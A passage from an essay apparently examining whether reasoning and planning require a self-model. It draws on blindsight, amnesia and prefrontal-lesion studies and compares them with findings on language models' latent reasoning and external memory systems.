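The bets are hard to interpret, however. *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering* shows that changing the size of the wager can change how often people bet high, because many people dislike losing more than they enjoy winning. Phillips adds that the best strategy in G.Y.'s task was to bet high every time. At even odds, someone who is right 70% of the time gains on average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the stake per bet, even with no idea which answers are right. G.Y.'s low bets may therefore reflect caution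 or a poor strategy.

Persaud and colleagues avoided some of these problems in a second betting study, published in 2011. They showed G.Y. weaker stimuli on his sighted side, so that he was equally accurate on both sides. Michel and Lau report in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* that he still claimed awareness on 43% of trials on the sighted side and only 3% on the blind side. He bet high equally often on both sides, so he wasn't more afraid of losing when he relied on his blind side. But on that side, his high bets were a poorer guide to which answers were right.

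Michel and Lau conclude that G.Y. knew he generally did well on his blind side but couldn't directly tell when he was doing well. He had kept a general belief about his own abilities but lost much of his sense of whether the answer he had just given was right. This supports treating these two kinds of self-knowledge as separate parts of a self-model.

### A threshold set for stronger signals

In 2012 Ko and Lau proposed that blindsight is largely a failure of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes. Their account uses the threshold from signal detection theory, which is the level an internal signal must pass before a person reports seeing something.

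Suppose the signal in a healthy person averages 0 when there is no light and 6 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A sensible threshold for reporting a light would be 3. Now suppose brain damage lowers the average signal for a light from 6 to 1.5 while the threshold stays at 3. The person will report only about 7% of the lights and sincerely deny seeing the rest. But if they have to choose which of two intervals contained a light, they can pick the one with the stronger signal and be right about 86% of the time.

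On this account, the person has not learned that their signals are now weaker, so the threshold stays where it was before the injury. According to Derrien and colleagues, Ko and Lau attribute this to disruption of the metacognitive system, which relies on the prefrontal cortex. They use this disruption to explain patients' denials and their low, inaccurate confidence.

In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) produced a similar split in artificial neural networks. One output of each network classified an image, such as a handwritten digit, and a second estimated the probability that the classification was right. They trained the second output with a target of 1 after each correct classification and 0 after each mistake. They then simulated damage to the primary visual cortex by multiplying all first-layer activity by 0.01.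 The small remaining signal stood in for the pathways that bypass the damaged area in patients.

The damaged networks could still discriminate between images, with a high d′ on average across 100 networks. But meta-d′, which measures how well confidence tracks accuracy, fell to about zero after roughly equaling d′ before the damage. Confidence was now low and had almost the same distribution for right and wrong answers. The researchers set the cutoffs between confidence levels separately for the damaged networks, so the result wasn't simply due to every rating falling below an old cutoff.

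The damage in this simulation was at the input, far from the part of the network that produced the confidence estimate. In the undamaged networks, classification and confidence also relied on essentially the same internal variable. So a system's confidence can become useless when the signals it receives are very unlike those it learned from, even without damage to a separate self-monitor. If an AI system has a separate confidence output, this would be a reason to test that output on unfamiliar inputs even when the system's answers remain good.

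The simulation was less successful as a model of patients with prefrontal lesions. Webb and colleagues also damaged the layer just before the two outputs, hoping to reproduce the effect of these lesions on confidence alone, but the damage did not affect confidence alone. It is also unclear whether blindsight patients' meta-d′ falls to zero, since some data suggest that it is reduced but still positive.

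Using confidence to explain a loss of visual experience raises another problem. Abid (2019), in *Deflating inflation*, objects that Ko and Lau assume, without argument, that people's thresholds and confidence ratings reveal what they experience. A person with their eyes shut may be very confident about what is in front of them, and a student reading Descartes may doubt everything they see without seeing any less. Ko and Lau's theory could explain patients' behavior without settling what, if anything, the patients experience.

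### Is it only poor vision?

Phillips uses the same theory to argue that blindsight doesn't involve unconscious perception. In the example above, he would treat the weakened signal of 1.5 as a conscious experience. It is so faint and unlike normal sight that the patient hesitates to call it seeing, but it is enough to support a good guess. This explanation needs only one visual signal and a cautious standard for reporting it, whereas the usual account adds a second, unconscious signal.

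If patients are only being cautious, changing the question should change their answers. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth tested this by showing G.Y. bright white spots in different parts of his blind field. When they asked him to press a button if he "saw" something, he almost never pressed it. When they asked him to press it if he was "aware" of something, he responded across large areas of the same field.

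Changing the available answers can have a similar effect. *Seeing without Seeing?* (Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient, G.R., who showed typical blindsight in the first two experiments. In a third, she could describe her experience on a graded scale, and her accurate answers seemed to depend on vague but conscious vision. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016) compared a two-option and a four-option scale for reporting awareness in another patient, S.L. According to Phillips, some of the answers she called guesses on the two-option scale corresponded to "weak experience" on the four-option one. When she reported no experience at all, she performed at chance.

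Michel and Lau dispute that reading of S.L.'s results. She performed at chance on four of the five tasks, yet she reported awareness on more than half the trials, so her awareness can't have been a good guide to the features she had to judge. They accept that patients are sometimes aware that something has happened. But this awareness could explain how a patient tells a horizontal line from a vertical one only if it included some clue to the line's orientation.

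Michel and Lau also question whether a threshold for reporting always reflects only caution. The brain might have a perceptual threshold, below which a signal produces no experience, separate from the standard a person uses in deciding what to say. The two would look the same in a simple test. Phillips considers a separate perceptual threshold unnecessary, while Michel and Lau cite visual illusions and animal experiments in which the measured threshold seems to shift because perception itself has changed.

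### When choosing beats detecting

A stronger challenge to Phillips comes from comparing yes-no tests, in which a person says whether a stimulus appeared, with forced-choice tests, in which they say which of two intervals or places contained it. Because a forced choice provides two signals to compare, d′ should in theory be √2 (about 1.4) times as high as in a yes-no test. A larger ratio would suggest that people can use some information to choose between the options but not to detect the stimulus.

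In *Blindsight and visual awareness*, Azzopardi and Cowey found that G.Y.'s threshold differed between the two tests, as Phillips would expect. With moving targets, this difference could explain the gap in his performance. But with stationary targets on his blind side, his forced-choice sensitivity was higher than the √2 rule predicts.

Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested that G.Y.'s threshold might drift from trial to trial. Drift would make his yes-no answers less accurate but would hardly affect forced choices, where he only has to pick the stronger signal. Phillips adopts this explanation and notes that the √2 rule sometimes fails in healthy people too. Michel and Lau reply that the drift needs explaining, because it appeared only for stationary targets on his blind side. They think his threshold may drift because he has no experience of those targets to keep it steady.

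Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, looked for the same gap in two macaques after removing each animal's left primary visual cortex. In the forced-choice test, a target appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. The yes-no test used identical targets, but on some trials no target appeared and the monkey had to keep its eyes still.

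On the damaged side, the monkeys chose the right place in 94% and 92% of forced-choice trials. That would require locating the target on about 88% and 85% of trials and guessing on the rest, but in the yes-no test they looked at the target only 51% and 58% of the time. A weak stimulus alone doesn't produce this gap, because with faint targets on the healthy side, their yes-no scores were 70% and 84%, close to the 67% and 82% predicted from their forced choices.

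Yoshida and Isa also varied how often a target appeared, which made the monkeys more or less willing to respond. The gap in sensitivity remained after accounting for this. If anything, the monkeys were biased toward responding to the damaged side, though the bias was statistically clear in only one. Excessive caution therefore can't explain why they missed so many targets, but a drifting threshold for responding still might. The monkeys were also working for juice, so their eye movements were not reports of what they experienced, and they gave no confidence ratings.

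Phillips makes a good case that patients' denials are an unreliable guide to what they experience. He is less convincing when he attributes all their unusual behavior to caution. Caution would make G.Y. bet high less often, but it wouldn't make him worse at betting high on his right answers rather than his wrong ones. Phillips suggests that extra noise in the confidence judgment could make him worse at this. That is possible, but it would still mean that G.Y.'s ability to discriminate between stimuli had partly separated from his ability to judge his own answers. For the question of whether reasoning needs a self-model, that separation matters more than whether a faint experience accompanies each guess.

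### What patients do not do with the information

Almost all this evidence comes from experiments in which the experimenter supplies the question, the possible answers and the moment to respond. Michel and Lau find no evidence that patients use information from the blind field outside the laboratory. In 1986 the psychologist Anthony Marcel remarked that a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind field. Phillips calls the example fanciful, because patients' remaining vision isn't good enough to recognize a glass.

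Tests of color show how little information blindsight may provide. G.Y. could tell red from blue 92% of the time when a patch appeared suddenly, but only 48% of the time, no better than chance, when the patch was there before he opened his eyes. He seems to have detected how strongly the change stood out, without seeing a color. Patients may fail to use such information partly because it is so limited, and because most get much better information from the sighted half of their visual field. Phillips adds that patients who require strong evidence before reporting a stimulus would also be less likely to act on it unprompted.

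Even under instruction, patients can have trouble using the information flexibly. In a 2008 experiment, Persaud and Alan Cowey showed G.Y. a striped pattern in the upper or lower part of his blind field. When they asked where it was, he chose correctly 64% of the time at high contrast. When they asked where it was not, he needed only to reverse his guess, but he still chose the pattern's actual location 62% of the time.

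Persaud and Cowey took this as proof that the information was unconscious. Phillips suggests instead that G.Y. followed his hunch and switched only when he clearly saw the pattern. He also asks why unconscious information should be available for a slow, deliberate choice but not for its opposite. On either explanation, G.Y. made only narrow use of the information. D.B.'s failure to compare two letters also suggests narrow use, although his poor perception of shapes may be enough to explain it.

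Blindsight shows that a person can discriminate between things without being able to report them normally or judge well how confident to be. It doesn't show that someone can plan or combine knowledge without a self-model, because the tasks require little of either and patients do poorly when a task adds even a small extra step. Blindsight also doesn't remove the person's goals or sense of self. G.Y. understood the instructions, remembered them over hundreds of trials and chose to cooperate, and he knew enough about his own condition to bet on his answers about stimuli he said he couldn't see.

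## Combining knowledge without a remembered past

A person with severe amnesia may follow an argument or solve a puzzle and not remember it a few minutes later. Such patients can show whether someone can combine knowledge without a record of their own past. That record is the part of a self-model that the Scientist AI proposal most clearly excludes.

Amnesia harms some kinds of memory much more than others. The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic memory, which stores dated events such as last year's birthday dinner, from semantic memory, which stores general knowledge such as what a birthday is. *Content-specific vulnerability of recent episodic memories in Alzheimer's disease* (Grande, Berron and colleagues, 2021) quotes his description of semantic memory as "a mental thesaurus". Implicit memory appears only as a change in performance. For example, someone can get better at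 a task with practice without being able to recall the practice.

### H.M. and K.C.

The patient H.M. had surgery for severe epilepsy in 1953. His surgeon, William Scoville, had noticed that removing tissue from one temporal lobe reduced seizures in two other patients. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* recounts that Scoville decided to operate on both sides of H.M.'s brain. The seizures eased, and H.M. could repeat six digits, but he could keep new information in mind for only about 30 seconds and could no longer store new events. According to *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory*, he no longer recognized the hospital staff and had forgotten the death of his favorite uncle three years earlier.

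His general intelligence survived. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports his IQ as 116 at age 44 and 112 at age 71–72 (the average is 100). But the study is about his language problems, so a normal IQ doesn't mean the operation harmed only his memory.

K.C. lost more of his past. A motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that is central to forming new memories, and damaged several other areas. Davidson, Drouin and colleagues report in *Memory as Social Glue* (2012) that he could no longer relive events from any period of his life. When asked about his childhood, he scored 2 out of 9 for events but 16 out of 21 for facts. His IQ was 88 on one test and 99 on another in 2003.

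On a drawing test, K.C. could still analyze a complicated figure while it was in front of him but could no longer retain it. He copied it perfectly, scoring 36 out of 36, but scored 4 when he drew it from memory immediately afterward and 0 after a longer delay.

Intelligence tests similarly present each problem in full, and an amnesic patient can finish most problems before forgetting them. The tests also use vocabulary and methods that H.M. and K.C. had learned before their injuries. The two men's scores are therefore good evidence that people can use knowledge without episodic memory, but they provide little evidence about whether people can acquire it that way.

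### Knowing oneself without remembering

K.C. still knew what he was like, even though his injury had changed him from an outgoing thrill-seeker into a reserved and tranquil man. More than ten years later, he rated how well a list of personality traits described him. His ratings agreed with his mother's view of his present personality, not her view of his old one, according to *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016). He must have learned about his new personality, or worked it out when asked, without remembering anything he had done since the injury.

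The amnesic patient D.B. (not the blindsight patient with the same initials) could not recall any event from before or after his cardiac arrest. His knowledge of facts was also impaired, but less severely. His ratings of his own traits still matched his daughter's ratings of him, but his ratings of her did not match her ratings of herself. Stanley Klein and his colleagues concluded that people store knowledge of their own traits separately from other general knowledge, and that this self-knowledge is unusually resistant to brain damage.

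Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that D.B. may not have needed a stored description of himself. He could have imagined a situation, noticed how he felt inclined to act and inferred the trait from that. Klein (2013), in *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge*, prefers the explanation that people store summaries of their traits and update them over time. He cites K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease who could no longer add to her semantic memory. She described her personality as it had been before the disease. If she had been judging herself by imagining how she would act now, she should have described the person she had become, unless the disease had also damaged her ability to imagine her own actions.

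One patient seems to show a closer link between memories and the self. S.G. lost almost all memory of his life after a heart attack at 43 and later described himself as "a new me". In *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (2023), Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues asked him to judge whether traits described him or a television presenter, then tested his memory for the words. Healthy people remember such words better after relating them to themselves. On a scale where 0 means no ability to tell old words from new ones, S.G.'s healthy comparison group scored 0.54 for words about themselves and 0.26 for words about the presenter, while S.G. scored 0.04 and 0.10.

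This result is weaker than it looks. S.G. recognized almost nothing in any condition, so he had little room to show an advantage for words about himself. The researchers compared him with two other brain-damaged patients, who had kept their old memories and whose advantage counted as normal. But one of them scored −0.02 for words about himself and −0.19 for words about the presenter, so his advantage came from scoring at chance on the first and below chance on the second. That patient was also, like S.G., less certain than healthy people about which traits he had.

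The evidence from K.C. and D.B. is more convincing, and it limits what amnesia can show about AI. These patients could no longer remember events from their past, but they still had a working idea of who they were, along with wishes and preferences. Their cases can show that reasoning survives without episodic memory, but not that it survives without a self-model.

### Learning from examples that leave no memory

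Brenda Milner asked H.M. to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that he received verbal instructions every time, so he had the facts he needed during the task and was not relying on skill alone. This makes his case more relevant to a system that receives its task with every request, because his skill lasted from one day to the next but someone else had to tell him what the task was.

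The weather prediction task comes closer to reasoning, because it requires people to learn from uncertain evidence. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes the usual design. On each trial, participants see one, two or three of four cards, which makes 14 possible patterns, and guess whether rain or sunshine will follow. One card goes with rain 75% of the time, and another goes with sunshine 75% of the time. Of the other two, one goes with rain and the other with sunshine, each 57% of the time. Participants don't know these figures, but they see the outcome after each guess.

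Suppose rain and sunshine are equally common and the cards provide independent evidence. The strong rain card gives odds of 75 to 25, or 3 to 1, in favor of rain. The weak rain card gives odds of 57 to 43, or about 1.33 to 1. Someone who sees both should multiply the odds to get about 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of rain. If the strong rain card appears with the weak sunshine card instead, they should divide 3 by 1.33 to get odds of about 2.3 to 1, which is a 69% chance of rain.

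Barbara Knowlton and her colleagues found that amnesic patients learned this task as well as healthy people for at least the first 50 trials. *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* notes that people with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease did worse. Both diseases damage the striatum, an area involved in forming habits. The amnesic patients' success shows that a person can learn a statistical pattern from many examples without being able to remember them.

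They may not have combined the odds, because a participant can do well by following the strongest card and ignoring the others, or by learning the usual outcome for each of the 14 patterns. The second method may be hard for amnesic patients, though. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that people with damage to the hippocampus had trouble learning what a combination of cues predicts (configural learning).

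Researchers also disagree about whether this learning is implicit. *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* argues that people who learn the task, including children, have insight into what they have learned. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* considers the possibility that people with amnesia have the same learning system as everyone else but learn at a different speed. A slow system would miss single events but still pick up patterns that recur over many trials. These disputes are about how the brain divides up memory. Under either account, the patients learned from trials they could not later recall.

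### Growing up with little episodic memory

H.M. and K.C. had learned to reason long before they lost their memories. Developmental amnesia is better evidence about what people need to learn, because it begins in childhood. It usually occurs after a shortage of oxygen around birth damages the hippocampus.

The best-known patient, Jon, was born at 26 weeks and has hippocampi about half the normal size. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* gives his IQ as 114 and says that he attended an ordinary school, though he often can't describe what he did earlier in the day. In *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) describe his visit to their laboratory on a day when the elevator at his train station was out of order and he had to climb 171 steps. When he arrived, he said he had taken the elevator as normal. Asked how he knew, he replied, "I always take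 the lift!" He had learned his usual routine but did not remember the climb.

Jon is not unusual among these patients. Elward and Vargha-Khadem describe a group of 18 with an average IQ of 95 but an average score of only 61 on a comparable memory scale. Their reading, arithmetic and working memory were normal, and they did very well on tests of vocabulary and of how concepts are related. By contrast, P.S., who suffered similar damage at age 40, kept her old vocabulary but had trouble with words that entered the language afterward. A young brain may be able to reorganize around the damage in a way an adult brain can't, though no one has compared the two groups on the same tests.

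This learning can be slow. Pauly-Takacs and Moulin (2025), in *Slowly learned but not forgotten*, taught 12 abbreviations, such as GDP, to C.J., a 15-year-old who had become amnesic after treatment for brain tumors at 11. He needed far more repetition than his 11-year-old sister, but five years later he could still explain nine, while she could explain three. He rarely knew where he had learned them, and said he knew what IMF stood for from a television quiz show. He may have come across some of the abbreviations again in the meantime, and the study compared him with only one person. Even so, he clearly gained lasting knowledge while remembering almost nothing of how he learned it.

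*Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* argues that semantic memory can't develop independently of the hippocampus. The damage in developmental amnesia is rarely complete. In the three patients who made the condition famous in 1997, the hippocampus was between 43% and 61% of its normal size. Some researchers think that so much shrinkage means almost all the neurons have gone. But what remains of Jon's hippocampus evidently still does something, because he remembers a few events, and a brain scan showed more activity there when he thought about those events than when he thought about ones he knew of only as facts.

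Cases of developmental amnesia therefore make it likely that a child can acquire broad knowledge with very little episodic memory, though perhaps not with none. They can't show whether a child could do so without goals, because these children wanted things and had parents and teachers who wanted things for them; they also knew who they were.

### Joining facts learned separately

Amnesic patients have more difficulty connecting facts they learned at different times. Someone who sees a face paired with an umbrella, and later the same face with a hammer, can infer that the umbrella and the hammer go together. Psychologists call this associative inference. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* concludes that hippocampal damage typically impairs such inferences while sparing memory for the original pairs.

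Pajkert, Finke and colleagues (2017), in *Memory integration in humans with hippocampal lesions*, tested five adults with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas on the right side of the brain. In one of them, the damage extended to the left side. Their IQs were normal. In each of four rounds, participants learned pairs of objects and faces and then answered questions by choosing between two options, so guessing would score 50%. On questions about the studied pairs, the patients scored 76% and healthy people scored 85%. On questions that required an inference, the patients scored 58% and healthy people scored 77%.

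Weaker memory for the pairs could explain part of this gap. A person who is right 76% of the time on a two-choice test knows about 52% of the answers and guesses the rest. An inference requires two pairs, and if memory for each is independent, that person will know both only about 27% of the time. Guessing on the others would bring the score to about 63%. The same calculation predicts about 75% for the healthy group, a difference of about 12 points, compared with the 19 that the researchers observed.

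The later rounds are harder to explain in this way. Healthy people's accuracy on inferences rose from 71% in the first round to 81% in the fourth, while the patients' accuracy fell from 65% to 55%, close to chance. The patients' memory for the pairs did not get worse. When Pajkert and colleagues counted only the inferences for which a person had remembered both pairs, the two groups were almost equal in the first two rounds, but the patients were 20 points behind in the last two. Healthy people may have begun to link the pairs as they learned them, once they knew what the test would require. This explanation is tentative because there were only five patients, but it suggests that they could connect two memories when asked a question, but not in advance.

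D'Angelo, Rosenbaum and Ryan (2016), in *Impaired Inference in a Case of Developmental Amnesia*, avoided the problem of weak memory by using connections that people already knew. For example, a ball of yarn goes with a knitted scarf, a scarf goes with ice skates, and skates go with a baseball glove. Participants then had to decide whether the yarn belonged with the skates or with an object from a different chain. N.C., who had a stroke shortly after birth, scored 98% on the familiar pairs during training but slightly below chance on questions that required him to bridge two or more pairs. D.A., who became amnesic as an adult after a brain infection, had shown the same problem in an earlier study. Healthy older people, who were also poor at learning arbitrary pairs, had no such difficulty bridging familiar ones.

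N.C. also had poor working memory, which might have made it hard to keep the scarf in mind while thinking about the yarn and the skates. That explanation doesn't fit D.A., whose working memory was normal. N.C. had trouble reaching a conclusion from things he knew, but he scored slightly above average on a test of visual reasoning in which all the information was on the page.

Other patients show the same lack of flexibility outside the laboratory. H.C., a woman with developmental amnesia, knew her neighborhood but had trouble describing a detour around a blocked road. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* (Rubin, Watson and colleagues, 2014) describes a taxi driver with hippocampal damage who could still use the main roads of his city but struggled when a journey required smaller ones, even though he had learned them all before his illness.

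The same damage could impair both memory of the past and the ability to join facts without one problem causing the other, so finding them together doesn't show that joining facts requires a remembered past. Rubin and colleagues argue that the hippocampus binds separate pieces of information together on any timescale. They cite experiments in which patients had trouble with relations between objects after delays of only seconds, and even when everything they needed was still in view. A person needs this binding both to remember that a certain friend was at a certain dinner and to connect yarn with ice skates. Losing it would impair both abilities, even though the inference about yarn doesn't use the person's own history.

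The hippocampus doesn't do this alone, either. N.C.'s hippocampi were normal in size, and his damage was in areas that connect them with the front of the brain. *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Necessary for Normal Associative Inference and Memory Integration* (Spalding, Schlichting and colleagues, 2018) found that damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex also impairs associative inference. D'Angelo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with damage there failed to make inferences from known facts, while people with hippocampal damage on one side succeeded.

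### The same difficulty in language models

A language model also has general knowledge without memories of acquiring it. Training builds the knowledge into its weights over many examples, and the model usually can't identify the source of a particular fact. The text of the current session serves as a kind of short-term memory, but the model loses access to it when the session ends unless a scaffold saves it.

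Like the people who learned to predict the weather, models can extract a pattern from scattered examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the results of individual coin flips, and it could then identify whether the coin was biased. They trained another on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and it could then identify the city as Paris without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

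Models can also fail in much the same way as N.C. A model that has learned the name of a woman's husband from one document and his birthplace from another should be able to answer where the woman's husband was born. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2025) tested this with invented facts. The models, which included GPT-4o, did no better than chance when they had learned the facts from separate documents and had to answer immediately. They succeeded when they could write out the intermediate step, or when both facts were in the prompt.

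The models could also combine an invented fact with a real one they had known since their original training. Their failure was therefore not a general inability to connect stored facts, and it may partly reflect the artificial way they had learned the new ones. N.C., by contrast, failed with connections he had known for years. Both had the information available but also needed a way to bring the right pieces together. A model can do this by writing, because each step it writes down becomes part of the text it can use for the next.

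An external memory is another way to combine knowledge. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that networks often fail to reuse what they have learned because they lack anything like episodic memory. When the researchers gave a network the relevant examples from its earlier training, it could use them to answer questions it had otherwise failed. The researchers chose those examples themselves, so the experiment shows that the right memory helps, but not that a system could find it unaided.

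*From RAG to Memory* (Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes HippoRAG 2, a system modeled on a theory of the hippocampus. It stores documents outside the language model, along with a network of links between the people, places and things they mention. To answer a question, the system follows these links to collect relevant passages, which may share no words with the question. On tests that required connecting information from different documents, it did about 7% better than a leading method that searches for passages similar in meaning to the question.

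The memory in such a system can consist entirely of documents about the world, with no record of what the system did, what it was trying to achieve or how its users responded. In people, the hippocampus supports both combining facts and remembering one's own life, so damage to it tends to impair both. Engineers can build a system that combines facts without remembering its own past. Many developers of assistants choose to add a record of that past by saving logs of earlier sessions.

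## Planning in brain-damaged patients and in neural networks

Planning can mean imagining one's own future, giving weight to later rewards, or searching through possible moves and their results. People usually do all three together. Someone considering a job abroad might picture living there, weigh next year's salary against the cost of moving now, and work out what they would have to do first. A non-agentic system would have no future of its own to picture and could take its values from the question, but it would still have to search. Some patients have lost one of these abilities and kept another, so their cases can show how much searching depends on the other two.

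### Imagining the future and valuing it

K.C., an amnesic patient who could no longer relive any event from his life, couldn't say what he would be doing the next day. When Endel Tulving asked him to describe his mind when he tried to think about it, he said it was blank. H.M. answered a similar question with "whatever is beneficial", according to *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*.

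Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues tested this ability in five amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain (*Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, 2007). The patients and ten healthy people imagined ten scenes and described them aloud. Seven were everyday settings, such as a beach or a museum, and three were events that might happen to them, such as one at Christmas. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy people 45.1. The patients' scenes also tended to be fragmented, more like separate images than one place.

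The problem doesn't seem to lie in the patients' idea of themselves, because they showed the same pattern when imagining a beach as when imagining their own Christmas, and they reported feeling as present in the scenes as healthy people did. Hassabis and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus supplies the spatial setting that holds a scene's details together. One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes normally despite severe amnesia, so people can apparently imagine scenes without being able to remember their past. But P01 still had about half the normal hippocampal volume, and *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* reports that scans showed activity in the remaining tissue.

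People who can't picture the future may still care about it. Psychologists study this through delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. A common formula for the present value V of an amount A after a delay D is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where k is the person's discount rate. At a k of 0.01 per day, $100 in 100 days is worth $50 now. At 0.05 per day, it is worth only about $17. If K.C. had lived entirely in the present, he should have had a very high k.

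Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, report that K.C. discounted rewards of $100 and $2,000 over delays of up to ten years much as healthy people do. So did three other amnesic people, including D.A. and H.C., who had trouble with inferences and detours. K.C. also understood that people can change the future but not the past. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, his score for living for the pleasure of the moment was very low, in the first percentile.

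In *The Hippocampus Contributes to Temporal Discounting*, Patt, Hunsberger and colleagues (2023) gave seven amnesic patients and 16 healthy people the usual questions about imaginary sums of money, and the patients again chose normally. But the patients gave less weight to delay than healthy people did in a second task, where participants could look at a photograph partly hidden by black lines immediately or wait up to 25 seconds to see all of it. The patients tended to keep choosing the full photograph even as the wait grew longer.

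Patt and colleagues think people can answer questions about money from general knowledge of what such sums and delays are worth to them. They have to work out the value of an unfamiliar reward as they experience it. K.C.'s normal choices may therefore show only that he had kept his old values, not that he could form new ones normally.

Imagining the future can still influence these decisions. Healthy people become more willing to wait for money if they first picture themselves spending it. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which patients with hippocampal damage did not become more willing to wait, though other amnesic people have.

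Amnesic patients can also reason about how events might have gone differently. In *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014), patients with damage to both hippocampi did this about as well as healthy people. So a person can value the future and reason about alternatives with little ability to picture either. But none of this is evidence of planning without goals, because K.C. and the others still preferred more money to less.

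### Planning with a map of the task

Psychologists use a two-step task to find out whether people plan ahead or just repeat what has worked. *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory* (Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which participants choose between two spaceships. Ship A flies to the purple planet 70% of the time and to the red planet 30% of the time. Ship B has the opposite odds. On arrival, participants choose between two aliens, each with its own chance of giving a reward. These chances drift slowly over 200 trials.

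Suppose a participant takes ship A, it makes one of its rare trips to the red planet, and an alien there gives a reward. A model-free chooser repeats whatever came before a reward, and so takes ship A again. A model-based chooser uses knowledge of where the ships usually go. Say they now think the best alien on the red planet has a 60% chance of paying and the best one on the purple planet has a 40% chance. The chance of a reward with each ship is then

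- ship A: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46
- ship B: 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54

So the model-based chooser switches to ship B, even though ship A has just led to a reward. If the reward had followed a common trip by ship A, both choosers would normally have chosen ship A again. It is therefore the choice after a rare trip that shows which method a person is using.

Vikbladh and colleagues gave this task to 19 people whose surgeons had removed the front of one temporal lobe to treat epilepsy. On average, the operation removed more than half of the hippocampus on that side. Healthy people with similar IQs used a fairly even mixture of the two methods, while the patients relied more on repeating choices that had been rewarded. Patients who had lost more of the right hippocampus planned less well, even after the researchers accounted for the total size of the lesion.

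The patients were also worse at remembering where objects were in relation to the edges of a virtual arena. Healthy people who were better at this tended to rely more on model-based planning, which suggests that both abilities use the same kind of map. The difference in planning between the groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and each patient still had one intact hippocampus. The patients also earned as many rewards as the healthy group, because the task gives about the same reward whichever method a person uses. They may have changed their strategy without entirely losing the ability to plan.

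Geerts, Chersi and colleagues (2020), in *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, built a computer model of how such a map could guide choices. The part that represents the hippocampus learns which states tend to follow which. For every pair of states, it stores a number M(s, s′), the expected number of future visits to s′ starting from s, with later visits counting for less. It stores the reward in each state separately, as R(s′). The value of being in state s is then

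V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

summed over every state s′.

Suppose that for someone standing in a hallway, M is 0.8 for the kitchen and 0.3 for the study. If the only reward is in the kitchen and is worth 1, the hallway has a value of 0.8. If the reward moves to the study, the value becomes 0.3 as soon as the person finds out, without their having to relearn the building. Another part of the model, which represents the habit-forming striatum, learns values directly by trial and error, so it would have to learn the new value gradually.

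This model shows how knowledge of what leads to what can be separate from knowledge of what is worth having. A non-agentic planner could hold the first kind of knowledge and get the second from the user. The separation is incomplete, though, because M describes where the agent tends to go given its present habits, which past rewards have shaped. A system that predicted the result of every possible action, including those it doesn't habitually take, would have a map less influenced by past rewards.

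### Looking ahead in Four-in-a-Row

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the front of the brain, also impairs planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) used the board game Four-in-a-Row to find out which part of planning suffers. Players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine grid and try to get four of their own in a line. The grid allows about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so no one can consider every way the game could go.

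Ten patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), eight with damage elsewhere in the brain and 30 healthy people each played 40 games against computer opponents that became stronger or weaker depending on how the player was doing. The researchers gave each player an Elo rating, the measure of strength used in chess. The median rating was −66 for the vmPFC patients, 33.5 for the other patients and 27.5 for the healthy people. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated about 100 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Among the patients, more damage to the vmPFC predicted weaker play, while the total amount of brain damage did not.

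Holton and colleagues then fitted a model of planning to each person's moves. The model scores a position by adding points for useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with the remaining square free, and subtracting points for the opponent's patterns. It explores the most promising line of play first, assumes both players will choose their best moves, and discards moves that look much worse than the best one. The fitted model gave three measures for each person: how far ahead they searched, how often they overlooked a pattern, and how well they judged the value of the patterns they noticed.

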